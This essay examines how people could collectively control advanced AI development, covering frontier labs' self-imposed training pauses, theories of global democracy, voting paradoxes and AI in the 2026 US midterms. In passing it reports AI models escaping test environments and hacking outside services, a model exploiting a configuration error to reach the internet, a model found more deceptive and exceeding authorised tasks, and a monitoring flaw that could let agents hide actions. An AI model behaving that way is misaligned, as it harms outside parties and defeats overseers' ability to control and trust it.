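# Institutions for collective human control over advanced AI

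## What collective control over AI requires, and who decides now

Collective control over advanced AI is the ability of a group of people, up to humanity as a whole, to decide by a shared procedure how companies and states build and use the most capable AI systems. Advanced AI includes today's leading general-purpose systems and their expected successors, including systems that could exceed humans at most mental work. Humanity as a whole has no such control now, because no institution lets the world's people or states make binding decisions about AI. Possible channels through which people's wishes could reach such decisions include elections, regulatory agencies, markets, treaties and assemblies chosen by lot.

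Frontier developers, the companies and state projects that train the most capable AI systems, work in several stages. In pretraining, a model learns patterns from a very large body of text and other data, using thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and is adjusted towards whatever earns high scores. The developer may then use the model internally, often to help build the next one, and may or may not release it to customers. A rule that covered only releases would therefore leave training and internal use unchanged.

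The first decision is whether to build a given kind of system at all. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should pursue recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, very carefully "if at all". Another decision is how fast to proceed, for instance how long a developer should wait before using one generation of models to help make the next. A third is which safeguards to use, given the computing power they need. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it covers. Somebody must also settle whose instructions a system follows when its user, its maker and a government want different things, and how to divide the gains among shareholders, customers,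 workers and the wider public. The sums involved are large. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, put the proceeds of Anthropic's stock-market debut at a record $81 billion.

### What counts as control

A group has collective control over a matter when it can decide what happens by a shared procedure, the decision takes effect, and the group can revise it later. Members of a housing cooperative who vote to replace the roof have this kind of control, because the manager has to hire the roofer and next year's meeting can choose a different one. If the manager could ignore the vote, it would be an opinion poll. A vote that bound all later meetings would take control away from future members. AI raises the same concern because some steps, such as publishing a model for anyone to download, cannot be undone.

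Influence is weaker than control. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, linked a cautious turn at OpenAI in September 2026 to warnings from former researchers and to resignations. Those people could put pressure on the company, but they could not make its decision. Consultation also falls short of control. A town council that listens to residents at a hearing about a new road, then builds it where it had always meant to, has consulted them but kept the decision for itself. Legitimacy, the right to decide for others, is also distinct from control, since an elected government driven into exile by a coup still has that right but no power to exercise it.

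People can get good outcomes without having any control. A benevolent dictator may give them exactly what they want, but they still control nothing, because they could do nothing if he changed his mind. This distinction matters for a common defence of careful AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the size of the risks depends on how people build AI and how societies govern it, and that the right choices can make the risks very small. He may be right about the risks, but that leaves open who controls the people making those choices.

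### Four tests, and who should have a say

Any channel for collective control faces four tests:

- Inclusion: whose wishes enter?
- Decision: by what rule do those wishes become one result?
- Effect: does the result bind frontier developers, including those that dislike it?
- Accountability: who can sanction or replace the deciders?

Doing well on one test does little to make up for failing another. A worldwide online poll could include a billion people without binding anyone to the result. A chief executive's order takes effect within hours, but only the people present when it is decided have a say in it.

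The best-known standard for deciding whom to include is the all-affected principle, the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. National elections instead give the vote to citizens. For most domestic laws, the two rules include roughly the same people, but they diverge when a decision has effects across a border. In 2026, an experimental OpenAI model got into an Australian health system's database, as Rai (2026) mentioned in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Australian voters do not elect the legislators who could regulate OpenAI's experiments in the United States.

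The principle has a well-known difficulty. Who is affected depends on what is decided, so it seems that somebody must know the outcome before anyone can say who is entitled to vote. One answer is to include everyone whom any option might affect. Critics find this absurd because it would give nearly everyone a say in nearly every decision, so that a stranger with a faint interest in a village's bus timetable would get a vote on it. Scaling each person's say to their stake would help, but somebody would have to measure the stakes. Advanced AI is a comparatively easy case. Its developers themselves predict large effects on disease, work and security in every country, so including everyone in the world seems about right. The principle does not specify what form the say should take. It could be a direct vote, a representative or a seat for one's government.

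### The pause question

A single question makes the channels easier to compare: should every AI training run that uses more than a set amount of computation, anywhere in the world, stop for one year? This pause question tests procedures, so a channel passes if it produces a binding answer, whether yes or no. At present the answer is no by default, because a worldwide pause needs every frontier developer to stop, and training continues as long as one of them prefers to go on.

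The question concerns the whole world because AI's harms and benefits do. It is also urgent if developers' forecasts are roughly right. In September, Amodei said he was alarmed because AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. This is one executive's worry rather than a measurement, but if it is even roughly right, an institution that needs three years to reach a decision will act too late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, who takes a full day to say hello.

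The hardest problem with the pause is that one capable developer can defeat it by ignoring it. Making half the planned cuts in carbon emissions still does roughly half the good, but if nine of ten AI developers stop, the danger from the tenth remains, and the tenth may be the least careful of them. The damage to the pause depends on how far behind that developer starts. One well behind the leaders might need most of the year to catch up, and the leaders would still have gained time for safety work. Amodei applies the same reasoning to voluntary rules. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports his view that self-regulation cannot be enough because a single company that fails to comply could endanger the public.

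Amodei nonetheless calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Whether a pause is feasible depends largely on institutions, and on whether any procedure could reach and bind every developer. Whether it is desirable is a judgment for the people entitled to decide. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. The first argument counts against a pause that those states escape or cheat on, but has much less force against one that holds everywhere. The other two apply to any pause. Amodei says his father died of a disease a few years before there was a cure, and a year's delay in medical research would presumably leave other families with the same story. Someone who weighs such losses heavily could oppose a pause and still strongly want a vote on it.

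### Who decides now

Only a few developers are at the frontier of AI. In the United States they are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and a group in China that includes DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI is not far behind. No third country has a comparable project, and about four in five of the world's people live outside both countries. Amodei has written of "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI. Ten or so is a sizable number of rivals to bring to an agreement, but it is very few organisations to be making decisions for eight billion people.

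In the second half of 2026, two of these companies stopped, restarted, delayed and withheld work on their most capable models. The decisions began with the July incident, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, and four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then let them resume case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. When it announced these measures on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold and smaller runs were continuing.

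OpenAI made these decisions itself. In its statement, it named no government, evaluator or rival that it had consulted, and it mentioned outside organisations only as parties it intended to involve later. It also judges its models against its own standard, the Preparedness Framework, an internal document that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework now that its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. The changes OpenAI described add safeguards, so the rewrite may well make the rules stricter, but the company could change them without anyone else's consent.

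A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models for 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*) and had teams of AI agents look for ways out of the rebuilt test environments. It fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. The public learned of the restart on 23 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

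Outsiders had some view of OpenAI's systems by then. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes. The evaluators could inspect and publish, but neither they nor OpenAI reported that they had a vote on the restart.

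On 28 September, between the pause and the restart, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks that users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had both set that bar and tested the model against it. Seven weeks later, on 17 November, the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, for professional use, as Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports.

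On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and longer if he was unhappy with progress on security. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The company also adopted a 14-day wait before any new frontier model may help build later ones. Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the gap to investor pressure, though this is the outlet's inference. Anthropic had agreed in October to independent evaluation by METR, but Amodei presented the measures as the company's own experiments and made no permanent commitment to them.

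In all these cases, the company's own directors could have overruled the executives, and shareholders could have done so less directly. No American regulator had a clearly established power to lengthen a training pause or forbid a restart, because Congress had not passed a law granting one, though it could have. Amodei's proposals of 30 November would let regulators block training, internal use or release where the risk was unacceptable.

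Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a company is slowing down by choice or because it has to. In the same week that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a slowdown with his staff, the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT tier because demand for Astra was straining its computing capacity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about Anthropic in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks the company sometimes gives up near-term advantage to do the right thing, sometimes does not, and sometimes has no real choice, for reasons that are hard to see. He also thinks the standard Anthropic wants others to match is far too low. A pause is weak evidence of how a company will behave next time unless the company explains its reasons and somebody independent can check them.

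The executives have themselves asked for coordination beyond each company's separate decisions. At the September staff meeting, Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, though agreement looked difficult. Amodei's essay of the same month proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible. The United States and China have since taken a first step towards this by agreeing on a hotline for AI incidents. Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting, so his plan does not endorse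 a pause. He also wrote that society must have a say in how people use the technology, and that a slower pace would give it more time to deliberate.

By late November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that developers commit to common limits which they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that Altman backed the plan. If developers kept to the limits, the plan would do better on effect than any single company's pause, because it would hold several rivals at once. It would do nothing for inclusion, since only developers would be parties to it.

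Amodei has gone further and asked for federal legislation, arguing that only law can secure general compliance. An act of Congress would give American voters, through their representatives, some control over these decisions, which they now lack. But about 96 per cent of the world's people live outside the United States, and almost none of them can vote for members of Congress.

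## Whether humanity can decide as one body

Any plan to give the rest of the world a say over AI assumes that humanity could decide something as one body. Many political theorists doubt that it could. They sum up the doubt in a slogan, "no global demos, no global democracy", where a demos is the group of people entitled to decide together in a democracy. Writers on the European Union used the slogan first, to explain why a union without a European people had trouble becoming democratic, and others extended the reasoning to the world. In full, the argument runs:

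1. Democracy works only where there is a demos.
2. The people of the world do not form a demos.
3. Democracy at world level would therefore not work.
4. An ideal that cannot work is not worth pursuing.
5. Nobody should therefore pursue global democracy.

Valentini, in *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?*, finds the second premise in writers such as the political scientist Robert Keohane, who thinks the world lacks both clear criteria for who may take part and "a sense of common destiny". She notes that "demos" can mean either the people who ought to have a say or the people who are able to run a democracy together. For the fourth premise, she holds that an ideal is worth pursuing if it is desirable, nobody has shown it to be infeasible, and people can reach it without excessive moral harm. Together, these points give her four readings of the slogan.

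One objection to the desirability of global democracy is that no decision applies to everyone in the world. Valentini replies that many do. If people deserve a say in the coercion they live under, border controls qualify, because they restrict the movement of everyone alive. If people deserve a say in whatever affects them (the all-affected principle), trade, finance and climate policy also qualify. The philosopher Thomas Christiano objects that the stakes are too unequal for equal votes, since rising seas threaten the Maldives far more than Britain. Valentini answers that democracy can give people a say in proportion to their stakes, and that some comparisons of stakes are beyond reasonable dispute. Stakes in AI are harder to compare when, for example, one person is a patient waiting for a new drug and another is a worker whose job may disappear. They are easier to compare for the risk of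 human extinction, because everyone stands to lose their life.

On another reading, global democracy would be good but would fail if anyone set it up now. Valentini accepts this reading because the world's peoples lack the mutual trust and shared principles that democracy needs, even for deciding a single issue. She imagines a democratic climate organisation voting that polluters must compensate those they harm, which would require the United States to accept millions of refugees from Bangladesh and the Maldives. Such a vote is almost unthinkable today, and the United States would probably refuse to comply. A worldwide vote to stop AI training would meet the same difficulty, since it would mainly affect companies in two countries.

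Valentini rejects the stronger claim that a global demos can never exist. Some theorists say that solidarity cannot stretch so far, but citizens of large democracies feel little solidarity with most of their compatriots either. Others say that people learn to be citizens only within particular states, and she replies that those states could teach a more cosmopolitan citizenship. Deep disagreement about values has not prevented democracy in India or Canada. Robert Dahl, who doubted that international organisations could be democratic, worried that voters could not follow politics on such a scale. National parties already summarise information for voters, and Valentini sees no reason why global parties could not do the same. She claims only that nobody has proved that a global demos will not emerge.

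The remaining reading concerns the harm that forming a global demos might involve. People may become a demos only by struggling together against a despot, in which case the world would first need a global despot. Valentini answers that this need not be the only route. Communities have often accepted a common government because violence between them had become too dangerous, and nuclear weapons give the whole world a similar reason to do so.

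Her defence of global democracy as a long-term ideal succeeds, and she claims no more than that. It helps less with the pause question, which may need an answer while global democracy is, by her own account, still infeasible.

### What a group needs in order to act together

Most of the dispute about a global demos has been over who belongs to it. Some theorists include everyone affected by a decision (the all-affected principle), while others include only people with a common culture and identity. List and Koenig-Archibugi (2009), in *Can there be a global demos?*, argue that neither criterion settles whether the members can act together. The people affected may disagree too deeply to give any guidance, and a people with a strong common identity may still have no coherent view on the matter.

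They start instead with agency, defining an agent as something that has beliefs and preferences and acts to satisfy its preferences in light of its beliefs. A group agent is a group that meets this definition as a whole, such as a company, a court or a working state. The passengers in a subway carriage don't meet it unless they start to organise. A demos is then a set of people, picked out by a suitable membership rule, who are able to form a state-like group agent by democratic means, even if they haven't yet done so. The population of a stable democracy has this capacity, but Yugoslavia's population lacked it as the country broke up.

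In practice, the capacity requires external coherence and internal cohesion. External coherence means that a democratic criterion, such as majority preference, yields collective preferences that do not contradict each other. Members need internal cohesion to accept and carry out decisions that some of them opposed. Cohesion depends more on what List and Koenig-Archibugi call meta-agreement, or agreement on what is in dispute, than on shared goals, though members may have to agree on a few fundamentals such as basic rights. Two people who both see AI policy as a choice between stricter and looser rules can recognise a moderate rule as a compromise. If one of them sees it as a question of safety and the other as a question of which country leads, they may find no compromise.

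Unlike shared identity, which concerns how people feel about one another, these conditions concern the pattern of their opinions, which can differ from issue to issue and change through discussion. The world's population may therefore be able to act as a demos on some issues but not others, and strangers with no common culture could in principle qualify. Whether the world's population qualifies on AI is an empirical question. Valentini builds on this account but requires more trust and common ground than meta-agreement provides. List and Koenig-Archibugi call their own remarks on cohesion very tentative.

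A coherent public would also need institutions able to act on its behalf. Even if everyone agreed to a pause, inspectors would have to find the training runs and courts would have to punish violations. *Democratizing Global ‘Bodies Politic’* treats this need as part of the boundary problem. It argues that the limits of a democratic unit should depend on the reach of its governing institutions as well as on its people, and it favours several global institutions with different boundaries.

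### The case for a democratic world state

*The Universal Republic* (Koenig-Archibugi 2024) has since defended the most ambitious institution of this kind, a democratic federal state with powers of taxation and enforcement. The state would be open to every population that chooses its representatives in free and fair elections. National and local governments would still make most decisions.

Critics have long predicted that a world state would end in tyranny or civil war. *A Democratic Global Polity is More Feasible and Desirable than Many Think* (Koenig-Archibugi, 2025) tests this prediction empirically. Koenig-Archibugi trained a machine-learning model on about 120 years of data to find which features of countries, such as wealth, inequality and ethnic diversity, predict how long democracy lasts. He then applied the model to the whole world as if it were one country. He reports that an initially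 democratic world state would be about as likely to stay democratic as the average country that had been a democracy at some point since 1900.

He rules out founding such a state by force, because nine states have nuclear weapons and the world has 27 million active military and paramilitary personnel. That leaves a voluntary pooling of sovereignty, of the kind that produced the United States and the European Union. He cites a survey by Farsan Ghassim and Markus Pauli of about 42,000 people in 17 countries, which found majorities for a democratic world government in every country except the United States. But Democracy Without Borders' *Book review*, by a board member of that campaign group, notes that support is much lower when the question mentions giving up national independence.

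The best reply is that the statistics are sound but may not apply to a world state. Every democracy in the data had other countries around it, so dissidents could flee abroad and foreign governments could put pressure on a usurper. If a world state turned tyrannical, its people would have nowhere to go. The collapse of a national democracy also leaves others standing, so the same risk of failure is much more alarming when there is only one state. Koenig-Archibugi's federalism reduces this danger because national governments would keep considerable powers, but a federation strong enough to stop AI training everywhere would need substantial power at the centre.

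Creating a world government might also do more harm than its existence could make up for, an argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* traces to Rousseau. A voluntary union would answer much of this objection, but the most important states could then decline to join. Some members may also want to leave later. *Can a World State Remove the Threat of Nuclear Annihilation?* (Pavković, 2015) discusses secession as a problem for a world state founded to prevent nuclear war. A seceding member with enough chips could restart the training that the rest had banned. Koenig-Archibugi does not estimate how likely a universal republic is in the foreseeable future, and he admits that favourable conditions are unlikely to arise everywhere at once.

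### When majorities run in a circle

Suppose the world assembled to vote on AI, and its people split into three equal blocs. The options are a one-year pause, a licensing system that lets training continue with permission, and no limits.

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause bloc | Pause | Licensing | No limits |
| Licensing bloc | Licensing | No limits | Pause |
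| No-limits bloc | No limits | Pause | Licensing |

Each of these rankings is defensible. Members of the no-limits bloc, for example, might prefer a pause to licensing because a pause ends after a year, whereas a licensing authority could last forever. Yet two thirds of the voters prefer a pause to licensing, two thirds prefer licensing to no limits, and two thirds prefer no limits to a pause. Every option loses to another, so there is no coherent answer to what the majority wants.

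If the assembly votes on two options at a time and keeps the winner, whichever option enters last will win, so the chair who sets the order chooses the policy. The mathematician Kenneth May proved that with only two options, majority voting is the only rule that accepts every combination of votes, counts voters equally, treats the options alike and responds positively to changes in support. But the result still depends on which two options are on the ballot. In a yes-or-no vote on the pause, a "no" means adopting some other policy. The pause wins by two to one if that policy is licensing and loses by the same margin if it is no limits.

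Other voting rules do not remove the difficulty altogether. Kenneth Arrow proved this in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951, revised 1963). Take at least three options and a finite group of at least two voters, each of whom ranks all the options, possibly with ties, and does so consistently: anyone who ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, also ranks x at least as high as z. No rule for turning the voters' rankings into a group ranking that is also complete and consistent can satisfy all four of these conditions:

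- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Weak Pareto principle: if every voter strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how the voters rank x against y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single voter whose strict preference between any two options always becomes the group's.

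The theorem rules out a guarantee of coherent collective decisions, but it does not establish how often cycles occur. If every combination of rankings were equally likely, cycles would become more probable as the number of voters and options grew, and the prospects for eight billion people would be poor. List and Koenig-Archibugi reply that real opinions are not random, and that even small departures from randomness can make cycles much rarer. Researchers have found few cycles in practice, although as of 2009 List and Koenig-Archibugi knew of no study that had looked at preferences across borders.

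Institutions avoid this problem by giving up one of Arrow's requirements. Relaxing the first does the least harm, if people's opinions allow it. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority cycles cannot occur when the options lie along one line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Here the line would run from no limits through licensing to a pause. Only the no-limits bloc breaks the pattern, because it ranks licensing last. If its members came to prefer licensing to a pause, licensing would beat both alternatives by two to one. A constitution cannot make people rank options this way, but discussion may bring them closer to doing so.

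List and Koenig-Archibugi use the founding of the International Criminal Court as a real example. In the 1990s, some governments wanted a strong, independent court, others wanted a weak one or none, and a third camp wanted a court subordinate to the UN Security Council. The two researchers use the delegates' arguments to reconstruct rankings that could have produced a cycle. After years of conferences, in which campaigners and legal experts worked to persuade undecided governments, 120 states voted in July 1998 for a strong court, with seven against and 21 abstaining. The case has limits as a model for AI. The voters were governments rather than people, and the conference chair's power to propose a single package also helped bring about the result. Neither the United States nor China has joined the court, and a pause without those two countries would leave most frontier training running.

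Other escapes depend on the voting rule. Under a points system, each voter might give two points to a first choice and one to a second. With three equal blocs, all the options tie. If the pause bloc has 36 per cent of the voters, the licensing bloc 33 and the no-limits bloc 31, the pause gets 103 points per hundred voters, licensing 102 and no limits 95. The pause wins, but if licensing is removed, no limits beats the pause by 64 votes to 36. A points system thus gives up independence, and it rewards people for adding or removing options tactically.

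A supermajority rule, requiring say three quarters of the votes for any change, prevents cycles by leaving the choice between most options undecided. The status quo then continues, which at present means that training goes on. A single decider also avoids cycles, but violates the condition of non-dictatorship.

### When the reasons pass and the conclusion fails

A group can contradict itself even on a yes-or-no question if it also has to give its reasons. Suppose three voters agree that a pause is justified if and only if the risk is unacceptable and a pause would reduce it.

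| Voter | The risk is unacceptable | A pause would reduce it | There should be a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ama | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boris | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

All three reason correctly, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Political theorists call this the discursive dilemma. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem is not limited to simple majority voting. For linked questions like these, no rule can accept every consistent set of individual judgments, count all voters equally, treat all propositions alike and always produce complete and consistent group judgments.

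The assembly must choose which votes count. If it votes only on the premises and draws the conclusion from them, it gets a pause, with reasons that everyone can examine. But two of its three members think the pause is wrong, and they have a motive to misreport their views. Boris, for example, could block the pause by denying that the risk is unacceptable. If the assembly votes only on the conclusion, it rejects the pause, as most members want, but has no shared account of why. If new evidence then shows that pauses do reduce risk, nobody can say whether the assembly should reconsider, even though that evidence would change Boris's vote.

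A supermajority rule can also prevent contradiction here. With two premises and one conclusion, a threshold above two thirds is enough, because three answers that each have that much support cannot be jointly inconsistent. In a body of three, that threshold requires unanimity, and Ama, Boris and Carla would not agree on any of the three questions. A constitution could instead have one body judge the risk and another judge what a pause would do. The answers would then be consistent, but each body would have to accept the other's finding even when most of its own members thought it mistaken.

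### Who could declare public buy-in

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, depends on a collective judgment of this kind. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable. Superintelligence here means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 repeats both conditions, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

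Neither text gives anyone the authority to declare the conditions met. The Statement does not specify which public has to agree, how large a majority counts as strong, or how to measure support. The institute's own polling found 64 per cent agreement with the Statement's position and 5 per cent support for the status quo, but this does not establish when people would be ready to end a ban. Support for lifting it would surely vary with the wording of the question, as support for world government does. If the choices were to keep the ban, replace it with licences or end it outright, each could lose to another in a majority vote. Even a commission with authority over both conditions might find by majority that each had been met, yet vote to keep the ban because most members doubted one condition or the other.

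The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, described it as simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. His description fits the scientific condition better than the condition of public consent. A safety regulator could in principle test whether a system is controllable, but people might reasonably refuse even a safe superintelligence, for instance because they did not want to live in a world where it did most of the work.

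The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that putting the Statement into practice would require a global organisation with practically unchecked power, which he thought worse than the problem. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* collects several replies. The blogger Scott Alexander defended agreeing on the aim first and working out plans later. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, pointed out that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice.

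Tegmark's comparison is a good defence of signing the Statement, but a weaker defence of the clause on lifting the ban. Campaigners against child labour could leave the definitions to existing legislatures that had the right to settle them, whereas no such legislature exists for a worldwide ban. Ball overstates what a ban requires, since states could agree on one and enforce it at home without creating a world authority. But they would still need some way to decide together when to end it.

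National bans avoid part of the difficulty. Miotti reports in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence on 8 September 2026, and that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced American legislation with the same aim. Parliament could later repeal a British ban, so Britain has a body entitled to decide that its public has changed its mind. But if every country made that judgment for itself, superintelligence would stay banned only until the first country able to build it decided that its own public had agreed to it.

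## Elections and legislatures

A national legislature can already make a binding rule about AI and repeal it later, which no institution can do for the whole world. Voters control such rules only indirectly. Their views on AI affect how they vote, the representatives they elect pass a law that binds frontier developers, and voters judge the result at the next election. This control depends on every step working. If people dislike a policy but vote on other issues, their representatives can safely ignore them, and if developers can avoid a law, public support for it makes little difference.

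### Opinions and votes

The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64 per cent of American adults called the pace "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) cites a September 2025 Gallup finding that 80 per cent wanted the government to keep safety and data-security rules for AI even if that meant slower progress.

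Public opinion is less clear on what should happen next. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September. Most wanted AI to slow down, very few wanted it stopped completely, and most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Those wishes conflict if the United States slows down alone, though a pause that also held in China might satisfy both. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, eight in ten of whom preferred a careful approach. They were divided on who should oversee AI, with 28 per cent choosing the industry itself, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president.

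Many more people also support regulating AI than are willing to vote on the issue. In October 2026, Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) found that 44 per cent of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, against 84 per cent for the economy. AI came eleventh of 16 issues, just behind gun policy. The 44 per cent figure probably overstates AI's influence on votes, because respondents could call any number of issues very important but had only one vote for each office. Among supporters of Republican candidates, 72 per cent said immigration was very important and 34 per cent said AI was. A Republican who wants strict rules on both has to choose between them if no candidate offers both.

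The AP Voter Poll of roughly 100,000 voters also suggests that people can be very concerned about AI without it deciding their vote. About six in ten thought AI would do more to hurt society than to help it, but only about a quarter called it a "crucial" factor in their vote, according to Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026). In the same poll, about nine in ten called the cost of living crucial or major. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that a third of Americans saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction in an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos.

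Data centres, the buildings that house AI chips, had more effect on voters than AI policy did. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports an NBC exit poll in which 23 per cent called them crucial to their congressional vote and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. But people who oppose a data centre may have no view on how AI models should be trained. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) carries researchers' analysis of their August survey of 1,000 adults. Asked why they opposed local data centres, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its makers.

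The same researchers found that opponents of data centres were more likely to intend to vote Democratic, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. This is some evidence that the issue changed how people voted, though people may also have adopted the position of a party they already preferred. The exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) suggest that the effect was limited. Most Republicans opposed having a new data centre nearby, and most of those opponents still voted Republican.

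Local ballot measures let people vote on data centres separately from other issues. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a count of 41 measures on restricting data centres in ten states, 40 of which voters decided against the industry. Such measures give a town nearly full control over what developers build there but almost no control over AI, since a company can train the same model in another state and sell it to the town's residents.

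### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Both sides of the argument over regulation spent heavily on the elections of 3 November, mainly through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on a race if they do not coordinate with the candidate. Leading the Future, with money from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted light federal rules in place of state ones. Public First, with money from Anthropic and Amodei, wanted stricter regulation. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that Public First, by its own figures, spent more than $63 million.

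Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, of whom 41 won, and Public First backed 17, of whom ten won. These rates are a poor measure of influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept which found that the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. The primary usually decides who wins a safe seat, and far fewer people vote in it than in the general election.

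The most expensive fight over AI was a Democratic congressional primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, who wrote the state's law on frontier AI, lost even though Public First spent $15 million for him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. After OpenAI's employees protested the campaign against Bores, Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million.

In November, several candidates who had made an issue of AI or data centres won:

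- In Colorado and California, Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who had written two of the most far-reaching state AI laws, won seats in the House with Public First's help.
- In Ohio, Sherrod Brown took a Senate seat from Jon Husted after a campaign that dwelt on Husted's vote for data-centre tax breaks.
- In South Carolina, Annie Andrews, whose platform included online protections for children, beat Senator Darline Graham. Two committees had spent $4.8 million on Graham, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, though NDTV Profit gives a lower figure for the network.
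- In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott. He had said the state would be the epicentre of AI development, then promised to stop issuing permits for data centres. She called his pause one "in name only".

Abbott's reversal is good evidence that electoral pressure can work, because he changed a policy before anyone had voted. The election results are harder to interpret. The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out that the president's party usually loses seats at midterms, and that voters were angry about prices and the war in Iran. Democrats would probably have gained many seats even if nobody had mentioned AI.

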